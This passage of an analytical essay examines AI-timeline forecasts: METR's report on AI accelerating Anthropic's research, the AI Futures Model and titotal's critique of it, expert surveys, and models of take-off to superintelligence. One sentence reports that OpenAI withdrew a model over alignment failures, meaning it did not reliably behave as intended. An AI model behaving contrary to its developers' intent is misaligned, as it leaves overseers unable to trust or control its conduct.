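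### The METR report and the November update

Less than three months later, the authors concluded that their model had been wrong about the present. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

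METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's figures if the causes' effects multiply, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

Accelerating progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster employees don't add. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

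The authors responded by keeping the model's equations and input distributions but using only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. The median became later when they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been rising faster than they would if they had gone from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

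Filtering is a sound way to update a distribution if the model is right, because it keeps the runs that match the evidence, and their inputs now look most likely. But fewer than 4% of runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would reach an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November, so the method relies on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered extreme. Such surprising evidence could also mean that some of the equations are wrong, which filtering can't correct. The authors looked for the cause of the surprise and reached no firm conclusion.

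They also used several simpler methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for November only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
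| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift employees report | Mid-2028 |

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better AI software can keep accelerating progress without additional hardware. The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and reported uplift leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But employees may overstate their uplift, which would make the last date in the table too early.

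The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December 2027 for SAR if the uplift that employees have reported is accurate. It gives July if AI wasn't meaningfully speeding up research a year ago, because all the acceleration would then have happened since. A lower estimate of past uplift therefore brings SAR forward, whereas in the August calculation a lower estimate of present uplift delayed AC.

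Each date from February 2027 to mid-2028 is roughly the centre of one method's forecast and has its own uncertainty, so the range they span isn't an 80% interval. The methods also depend on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress has been unusual, or if METR measured it badly, several dates will be wrong together.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed it from the published report because it could have helped competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

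Mowshowitz found the estimate unsurprising because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid progress. He notes that the case for an acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. But Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

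Lifland and colleagues used these methods to reach their overall forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The second half of their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is more definite than their numbers. Their individual probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, and those at the low end thought it more likely to arrive later.

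Mowshowitz's forecast in *Quickly, There’s No Time* is slightly later. He says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

All these dates assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Someone who wants to know when AI will actually arrive has to add the chance that somebody does. If *s* is the probability of a deliberate slowdown, the unconditional curve is a mixture:

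*F*(*t*) = (1 − *s*) × *F*(*t*, without a slowdown) + *s* × *F*(*t*, with a slowdown)

Halstead's August forecast for AC illustrates the effect. Assuming no slowdown, he gave AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would keep AC from arriving before 2035. The unconditional median is then the date by which his no-slowdown forecast reaches 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Interpolating between his figures puts this in late 2032, almost four years after his no-slowdown median, even though his technical views haven't changed.

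The early end of the distribution moves much less. The unconditional 10th percentile is the 14th percentile of the original forecast. Arrivals without a slowdown account for at most 70% of the total, so the 90th percentile now depends on how long the slowdown lasts, which even a perfect model of AI research couldn't predict.

A forecast should probably make a slowdown more likely when technical progress is rapid, since rapid progress gives governments and companies more reason to intervene. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without a slowdown, SAR has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if research is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard, or 60% on average. A slowdown would rule out arrival by then. If a slowdown is 30% likely in both cases, the overall probability of SAR by the end of 2027 is 42%. If a slowdown is 50% likely when research is easy and 10% likely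 when it is hard, its overall probability is still 30%, but the probability of SAR by the end of 2027 falls to 36%.

"If nobody slows down" can have two meanings. In this example, if someone could guarantee no slowdown, SAR would have a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But among the futures in which no slowdown happens, SAR arrives by then in only 51% (0.36/0.7), because research is more often hard in those futures. The AI Futures Project's condition is best read as the guarantee, because it concerns what is technically feasible. Forecasters who use the second meaning should give a later date even if they agree about everything else.

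Events in 2026 make it hard to justify a near-zero chance of a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as intended. It also describes a White House accord that allowed AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

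But these events wouldn't all affect the date of SAR equally. A company reaches SAR when the system works inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. Cancelling a release therefore delays SAR only if the company also trains its next models more slowly or uses its existing ones less in research. An agreement on safety standards might have no effect on the date, while a limit on training could postpone SAR by years. To estimate the unconditional date, a forecaster needs a probability for each kind of slowdown and a distribution for the delay it would cause.

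## Disagreement between models and between experts

A Monte Carlo simulation varies a model's inputs but not its equations, so the spread of the results leaves out model uncertainty, the chance that the equations are wrong. If a model wrongly assumes that progress speeds up as AI improves, every run contains that mistake.

A forecaster can allow for this by treating the choice of model as one more uncertain factor:

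P(arrival by *t*) = the sum, over all models, of P(model is right) × P(arrival by *t* if that model is right)

No model is exactly right, so "right" has to mean close enough to give a useful date. The list also needs an entry for models nobody has thought of. A simulation can supply the second probability in each term, but the weights have to come from judgement.

With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder (AC), but in December 2025 he put his own median at mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made these changes mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent. He had also adjusted the result of the group's previous model, moving its median for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thought the later date looked better.

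The project also reported that rebuilding the model had changed its forecasts more than new evidence had. If improving the equations moves the forecast dates by three to five years, that shift is a rough measure of how uncertain the equations were.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. That model forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", a forerunner of AC. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need.

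The forecasters divided most of their probability about equally between two curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, while on the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one.

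It is an odd curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings, however many there are, is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever AI can do at the start. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years, which was Lifland's requirement, if AI gave no extra help with research:

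| Horizon at the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 91 months | 40 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the starting value from 15 minutes to one minute delays the exponential forecast by a year and a half, but the superexponential one by less than three months. When a Reddit user tried an absurd starting value of 15 nanoseconds in the forecast's own code, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. Current ability is one of the few inputs a forecaster can measure, so it is worrying if changing it hardly affects the result, because the dates then come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

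The simulation also left out uncertainty about some important inputs. It started every run at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimates had error bars. It also fixed the reduction in doubling time at 10%, which titotal found to be among the model's most influential numbers. The simulation sampled many other inputs, and readers could not tell from the smooth distribution it produced that these two were fixed.

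titotal ran the model backwards as well. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. A check like this costs little and can expose a bad equation before the future does.

METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and the fits were about equally good. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting particular data, but endorsed none of them. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

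### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of their model. They also dropped one argument for acceleration. It relied on companies now releasing models sooner after training them, which titotal had pointed out would make growth look faster than it was.

They also admitted that their write-up had not made two things clear. Even their "exponential" case accelerated once they included AI's help with research. And the forecasters had used their own judgement to set the date when AI would master a set of research tasks, although the write-up presented a curve fitted to test scores. Lifland had already prepared an updated model that gave the 10% figure a range.

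The updated medians were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but the model still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and the authors did not concede that their conclusion was wrong. They said that someone confident that the trend had no built-in acceleration should assign a lower probability, though still above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model.

They defended the acceleration by arguing that long tasks may differ less from each other than short ones do. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This seems plausible for horizons of many years, but it gives little reason to expect acceleration in the range from minutes to weeks, where the model also applied the curve.

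titotal and the authors disagreed more deeply about what to do when there are no data. titotal thought that extra equations make a model worse if nobody can test them. The authors replied that leaving out an important factor is also a guess, and usually a bad one. They considered their model the least bad one available. It would be hard to forecast AC without some guess about acceleration, but titotal showed that the forecast should have reflected much more uncertainty about which guess was right.

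The choice of curve still mattered in the rebuilt model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that using an exponential trend instead of a superexponential one moved the forecast date for AC by five years. A reader who made the same change on the project's website got 2042.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

titotal and the authors both relied on METR's time horizons. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that these horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 about AI's work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The second figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

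Extrapolations of METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR based its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant area may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes much of the rest to the difference between benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to mark as right or wrong, and real research, which is messier.

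A difference in level and a difference in growth affect a forecast differently. Suppose AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours:

| Horizon today | Time per doubling | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (33 × 16 minutes) | 4 months | 31 months |
| 16 minutes | 4 months | 51 months |
| 16 minutes | 8 months | 103 months |

The lower starting point adds 20 months to the wait. If real-world horizons also take twice as long to double, the whole wait doubles. Naam's evidence of slow growth inside OpenAI, which covers June to October 2026, could therefore matter more than the 33-fold gap, but four months is a short period to estimate a trend from.

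The best reply concerns the 2,000 hours. Forecasters can allow for messy work by requiring a longer horizon on the benchmark. Lifland did this in 2025, when he set his requirement at ten years partly because of the limitations of METR's tasks. Using the 16-minute figure with a requirement like his would count the same problem twice. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a gap, but he reports a gap of more than a hundredfold between its scenario and real work, so its allowance may have been too small.

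More recent forecasts also depend less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues moved their SAR forecast to 2027 mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Short horizons are compatible with rapid progress because AI that fails at most long tasks could still speed up research considerably if people can easily spot its failures and run it many times.

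It is less clear how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR attributed most of it to AI, based on evidence that outsiders can't check. Naam's figures are a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons literally, but they are weaker evidence against the 2027 forecast, which has to be judged by what happened inside Anthropic.

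### Averaging two models

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks two models are equally likely to be right. The early model has a median of 2028 and gives a 90% chance of arrival by the end of 2031. The late model has a median of 2045 and gives a 10% chance by the end of 2033. Her distribution is an equal mixture of the two.

At the end of 2031, the early model's probability has reached 90%, and half of that contributes 45 percentage points. The late model's probability is only about 4%, so it adds two points. The combined probability is 47%, and it reaches 50% late in 2032.

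The combined median is 2032 because most of the early model's probability falls before that year and most of the late model's falls after it. 2032 is not the most likely year under either model. If both waits are lognormal, the early model's distribution peaks in 2028 and puts about 4% on 2032, while the late model's peaks around 2037 and puts less than 3% on 2032.

This makes the median very sensitive to the weights:

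| Weight on the early model | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | End of 2027 | Late 2030 | Early 2059 |
| 50% | Early 2028 | Late 2032 | Mid-2063 |
| 40% | Early 2028 | Early 2036 | Mid-2067 |

Few people could say whether they trust a model 40% or 60%, yet the choice moves the median by more than five years, though it hardly changes the 10th percentile. Someone with these beliefs would do better to describe the two possibilities than to report "2032".

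She might instead average the two medians, which gives mid-2037. That makes sense if both models are noisy measurements of the same thing and their errors tend to cancel, but less sense if only one model is right about acceleration, because there is then no reason to expect the truth to lie between the medians. Under the mixture, AI has a 61% chance of arriving before mid-2037.

### Surveys of experts

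The same arithmetic applies to experts, who disagree at least as much as models do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has four times surveyed researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098.

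Earlier rounds had the same inconsistency. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the 2016 questions as logically equivalent, although the median answers were 45 and 120 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the dates for all occupations in the next two rounds:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
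| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the date for every occupation is later than the date for every task because it also requires companies to adopt the technology. But AI Impacts asks only whether the machines could be built, though some respondents may still have thought about adoption. Others may have pictured a particular job, such as nursing, and found it harder to imagine a machine doing that job than one doing "every task". Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

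Quoting either date alone would therefore mislead readers. The surveys are better evidence of which way opinion is shifting, since both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022.

These surveys also cover only some of the relevant experts. In the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. Low response rates can bias a survey if people with strong views are more likely to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the steps taken to reduce and measure such bias in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people underestimate how robust the method is, perhaps partly because the 2022 write-up was so short.

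Individual answers varied widely. In the 2022 and 2023 results that Ord reproduces in Forethought's essay, the combined forecasts for machines that do every task had 80% intervals that ranged from years to centuries.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and finds new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

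But the question asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario matched reality best, so the answer isn't a probability. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of her colleagues to see it as rapid would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report.

Different groups of experts also give very different dates. The institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at most non-physical work. In February 2026, the median answer from 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk was an even chance of AGI by 2033. The groups answered different questions, but this probably doesn't explain the whole 17-year gap. People who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to work on its risks, and in that work they spend more time with others who expect the same.

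### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord thinks that this persistent disagreement is itself a reason for broad timelines. His argument has four steps:

1. Well-informed people disagree by many years about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Some of those who disagree with you are your epistemic peers, people about as likely as you to judge the question correctly.
3. You should therefore give their forecasts substantial weight.
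4. A weighted average of forecasts that differ this much is broad.

Someone with a narrow distribution has to think her peers very rarely see things more clearly than she does. Ord replies that a peer sees things more clearly half the time.

The last step matters even when the other model gets little weight, as the two models from the previous example show. Someone who fully trusts the early model has a 90th percentile of 2031. Giving the late model a 5% weight moves that percentile to early 2033, a 10% weight to late 2035, and a 20% weight to about the end of 2045. She can therefore consider herself much more reliable than those who disagree and still end up with a broad distribution. Likewise, someone who favours the late model but gives the early one a 20% weight has to move her 10th percentile from 2033 to 2028.

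The AI Futures Project argues that most AI researchers haven't thought much about forecasting AGI, and the effect of question wording on their answers supports this. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting the rate of AI progress. Ord argues that experts in other fields have evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to assess. That is a good reason not to dismiss economists who doubt that growth can accelerate quickly, but not a good reason to give every survey respondent equal weight.

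People inside AI companies have evidence that others lack. They also have a financial interest in AI, and many joined because they already expected it to be important. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff were also more likely to say that AI reduced the time for a task to a quarter or less, at 59% compared with 26% of the adults who used AI at work. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in expectations comes from better evidence and how much from who chooses to work at Anthropic.

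The experts are not all peers, but Ord's argument requires only a chance of more than about one in ten that those who disagree are right. The main danger is circular reasoning, where someone judges an expert unreliable only because the expert disagrees with them.

Forecasters who disagree are often forecasting different events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In response, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, and 3.9% said that it was impossible. These two groups were almost certainly using different thresholds. Averaging the researchers' dates would produce a wide distribution, but part of its width would come from the ambiguity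 of the term "AGI".

Ord has a better example, from 2023, in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. Since then, Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and Erdil's earlier. Experts therefore still disagree when they forecast the same event, but by less than the range of published AGI dates suggests.

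Many forecasters in AI safety know each other and read the same reports, so their forecasts may not be independent. Mother Jones calls them "a small world" and notes that Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who also expects very rapid progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* records that several of these forecasters revised their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

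Shared evidence makes agreement less informative. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a survey question about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that the answers aren't independent judgements, because the models have probably learned from published polls and their developers made similar choices in training them.

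A lack of independence among experts supports Ord's conclusion. If experts share a mistake, the truth may lie outside the whole range of their forecasts, so the average of their distributions is too narrow. The lack of independence also weakens the common argument that early dates must be right because so many forecasters have recently converged on them.

Ord's argument therefore works well for someone who has no special evidence. It doesn't determine where the median should be, and it allows the weights on different experts to change. A person who had seen Anthropic's unpublished data might reasonably give much less weight to experts who hadn't. Ord also notes that many individual experts have broad distributions, which supports his conclusion even for readers who trust only one expert.

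### False precision

A 90th percentile of "October 2070" looks more exact than anything a forecaster could know. Critics of such distributions argue that nobody has enough evidence to choose one distribution over many others, so rounding the date would not solve the problem.

One participant in the debate over titotal's critique was willing to take seriously that knowledgeable people found an early date plausible. But he considered this a completely different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of a well-supported trend, and thought the model's graphs had made one look like the other. Lifland mostly agreed, although he said METR's data gave the model some empirical support. He accepted that the forecast's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust it, but hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared readers would then dismiss the forecast altogether.

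Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can derive a probability from the frequency of similar events, as insurers do, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that neither was available for AI, which left only subjective judgement. A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't validate that judgement, because it reveals little about accuracy on rare and unprecedented events. They also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason.

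This objection is weaker for timelines than for extinction because forecasters can measure trends in AI's abilities and test their methods on milestones that are months away. The objection is strongest for the right tail, where no one will be able to check the forecast for decades, and for any date that depends mainly on an untested curve.

The reply is that refusing to give a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if AI arrives by the end of 2030. It is worth buying only if the probability of that is above 20%. A government that declines to buy it is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no official has written down a number. Stating the number at least lets others dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still insist that the government should prefer measures worth buying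 on almost any estimate.

With imprecise probabilities, a forecaster keeps a set of distributions and treats each as permissible, instead of choosing one. If her set contains the early and late models, the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is anywhere from 2% to 83%. The $20 million measure is worthwhile on the early model but not on the late one, so the set doesn't settle whether she should buy it. A measure that cost $1 million would be worthwhile on both. If she instead gave the models equal weights, the probability would be 43% and either measure would be worth buying. Using the set, she can see that the case for the $20 million measure depends on weights she may be unable to defend.

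The philosopher Adam Elga raised a well-known difficulty for this approach in 2010. In a version of his example, one bet loses $10 if AI arrives by the end of 2030 and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if AI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Anyone with a single probability for AI arriving by then will want at least one of the bets, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose probability ranges from 2% to 83% has no clear reason to take either bet when considering each separately, and may turn down both and miss the guaranteed profit.

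She could avoid this by considering the two bets together. That works if she knows both are coming, but a government deciding on one AI policy seldom knows which choices it will face next, so it probably needs weights, even rough ones. It can still try a range of weights, as in the table of mixtures, and see whether the decision changes.

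## Distributions for the speed of take-off

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for superintelligence had a much longer right tail than his distribution for TED-AI. Most of the difference came from the chance that AI would match top human experts and then improve slowly.

Once AI does AI research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next one. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates if the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty, even slightly, and otherwise fades unless companies keep adding chips or people. Take-off speed is more sensitive to small changes in assumptions than arrival dates are. A small change in the strength of the feedback from AI research can turn a two-year take-off into one that lasts more than ten years, whereas in the uplift calculation for the Automated Coder (AC), a slightly longer doubling time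 made the arrival date only slightly later.

### Doubling times that shrink or grow

Forecasters can describe the feedback with a parameter *b*, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take:

*d* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. If *b* is 0.7, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months. Infinitely many doublings would then take a finite time, 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, as on the superexponential curve for time horizons. If *b* is 1.2, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months, and the total time grows without limit.

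| *b* | Research 32 times as fast (5 doublings) | Research 1,024 times as fast (10 doublings) | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 25 months | 39 months | 60 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.1 | 37 months | 96 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 156 months | No limit |

If the first doubling took half as long, every figure in the table would halve. A change in *b* has a larger effect the further AI has to go, because the formula raises *b* to the power *n*.

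Using a best guess for *b* can therefore be very misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks *b* is either 0.7 or 1.2, with equal probability, and that superintelligence needs ten doublings. Take-off then lasts either 1.6 or 13 years. If she puts the average *b* of 0.95 into the formula, she gets four years, which she considers impossible.

No real process can double infinitely often in 20 months. Research would reach some physical or practical limit first, so a *b* below 1 describes only part of a take-off. The value of *b* may also change along the way, since the easiest gains may run out or a new method may make more easy gains possible.

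### The AI Futures Project's results

The AI Futures Model calculates *b* for the period after AI has fully automated AI research. It counts only improvements in research taste, not extra computing power or better coding. The result depends on how much more the best researchers learn from each experiment than typical researchers do, how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

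With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the median *b* was about 1.2, so in the middle case each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and *b* was below 0.7, roughly the median in the take-off model behind *AI 2027*, in 17%. Take-off was slower in the new model mainly because the team had changed its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste would improve. The team based the new estimate on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

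A *b* above 1 doesn't rule out a short take-off in the full model, which lets computing power grow and coding improve as well. Lifland also adjusted the model's results using his own judgement:

| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

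He barely changed the chance of a take-off within a year. Most of his adjustment went to take-offs of one to three years, because the model leaves out AI's ability to design and make better chips and to automate the rest of the economy. Those changes take longer than software improvements, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less computing power.

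Lifland thought that unknown mistakes probably made the model's take-off too fast and its date for AC too early, but that the sources of acceleration missing from the model had a larger effect on take-off. Kokotajlo also adjusted his forecast towards a faster take-off, though he trusted the model less for take-off than for the arrival of AC. He expected little evidence about take-off in the following year and thought that disagreements over how to model it mattered more than better values for the inputs.

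In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its model to account for the training a company has to do before a software improvement appears in a new AI model. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this makes very fast take-offs less likely. In the example where *b* is 0.7, the eighth doubling takes two weeks. If training made every doubling take at least two months, ten doublings would take 27 months instead of 19. The same limit would not affect a slower take-off, such as the example where *b* is 1.2, because every doubling there already takes at least six months.

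Halstead also applied random caps and floors to the length of take-off in his August forecast. A cap shortens runs in which take-off would otherwise last implausibly long, and a floor lengthens those in which it would be implausibly short. Drawing these limits at random keeps the adjusted runs from clustering at a single length. With a fixed floor of six months, every shorter run would last exactly six months, which would make that length look far more likely than seven months.

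### Davidson's models

In Davidson's 2023 model, take-off starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when AI can do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. Lifland was forecasting a different period, though his numbers look similar. Much of Davidson's take-off could happen before AC, and it ends with AI that can do every cognitive task but need not be superintelligent. Davidson also didn't claim that his model described the period after full automation well.

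In 2025 he and Tom Houlden studied that later period in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to estimate how much progress AI could make through better software alone, with no additional chips. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

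The 60% is higher than the 38% of runs in which the AI Futures Model's doublings got faster, but the outcome it refers to doesn't require doublings to get faster. Suppose the efficiency of AI software normally doubles every six months, so three years bring six doublings. If full automation immediately makes research five times as fast, the next doubling takes 1.2 months. Even if each doubling after that takes 20% longer than the last, all six take just under a year. A large initial jump can therefore fit three years of progress into one even while progress is slowing.

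Davidson and Houlden's evidence is mainly trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, while the AI Futures Project uses estimates of research taste. Efficiency has been measured for longer. Research taste may be closer to what limits research once AI can do all the coding, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

### Date and speed together

Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive requires a joint distribution for the date of AC and the length of take-off, which gives a probability to every combination of the two. Separate distributions aren't enough because they don't show whether an early AC tends to come with a fast take-off.

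In the AI Futures Model, the two are correlated. Among the December 2025 runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had a *b* lower than the old model's median, compared with 17% of all runs. Part of the correlation comes from inputs that make automation more helpful both before and after AI masters coding. But the forecasters also assumed a correlation between the speeds at which coding and research taste improve, so the result partly reflects their judgement.

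Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection was right. He thought late arrival of AC might lead to an extremely fast take-off, because companies will have built up far more computing power by then. The first methods to reach AC will probably also use it wastefully, which leaves room for quick improvements.

The invented numbers in the table show how much this disagreement matters. AC arrives in either 2028 or 2034, and superintelligence follows either one or six years later. The main figures are for a forecaster who expects early arrival to go with fast take-off, and the figures in brackets are for one who expects it to go with slow take-off.

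| | Take-off takes 1 year | Take-off takes 6 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC in 2028 | 30% (10%) | 20% (40%) | 50% |
| AC in 2034 | 10% (30%) | 40% (20%) | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Both forecasters would publish the same two distributions, with even odds on each date for AC and a 40% chance of a one-year take-off. But if AC arrived in 2028, one would put the chance of a one-year take-off at 60% and the other at 20%. The first therefore gives superintelligence by the end of 2029 a 30% chance, and the second gives it 10%. A reader who assumed that date and speed were independent would calculate 20%, which matches neither forecast.

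Probabilities for two milestones by the same date determine part of their joint distribution. The members of the AI Futures Project who gave TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must give a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at least 65%, since an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything can also do AI research. Suppose one of them gives SAR 80%. Then in about four-fifths of the futures where SAR arrives before 2028, TED-AI does too. If SAR arrives in the second half of 2027 in one of those futures, take-off from SAR to TED-AI happens within six months.

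### Whether the feedback sustains itself

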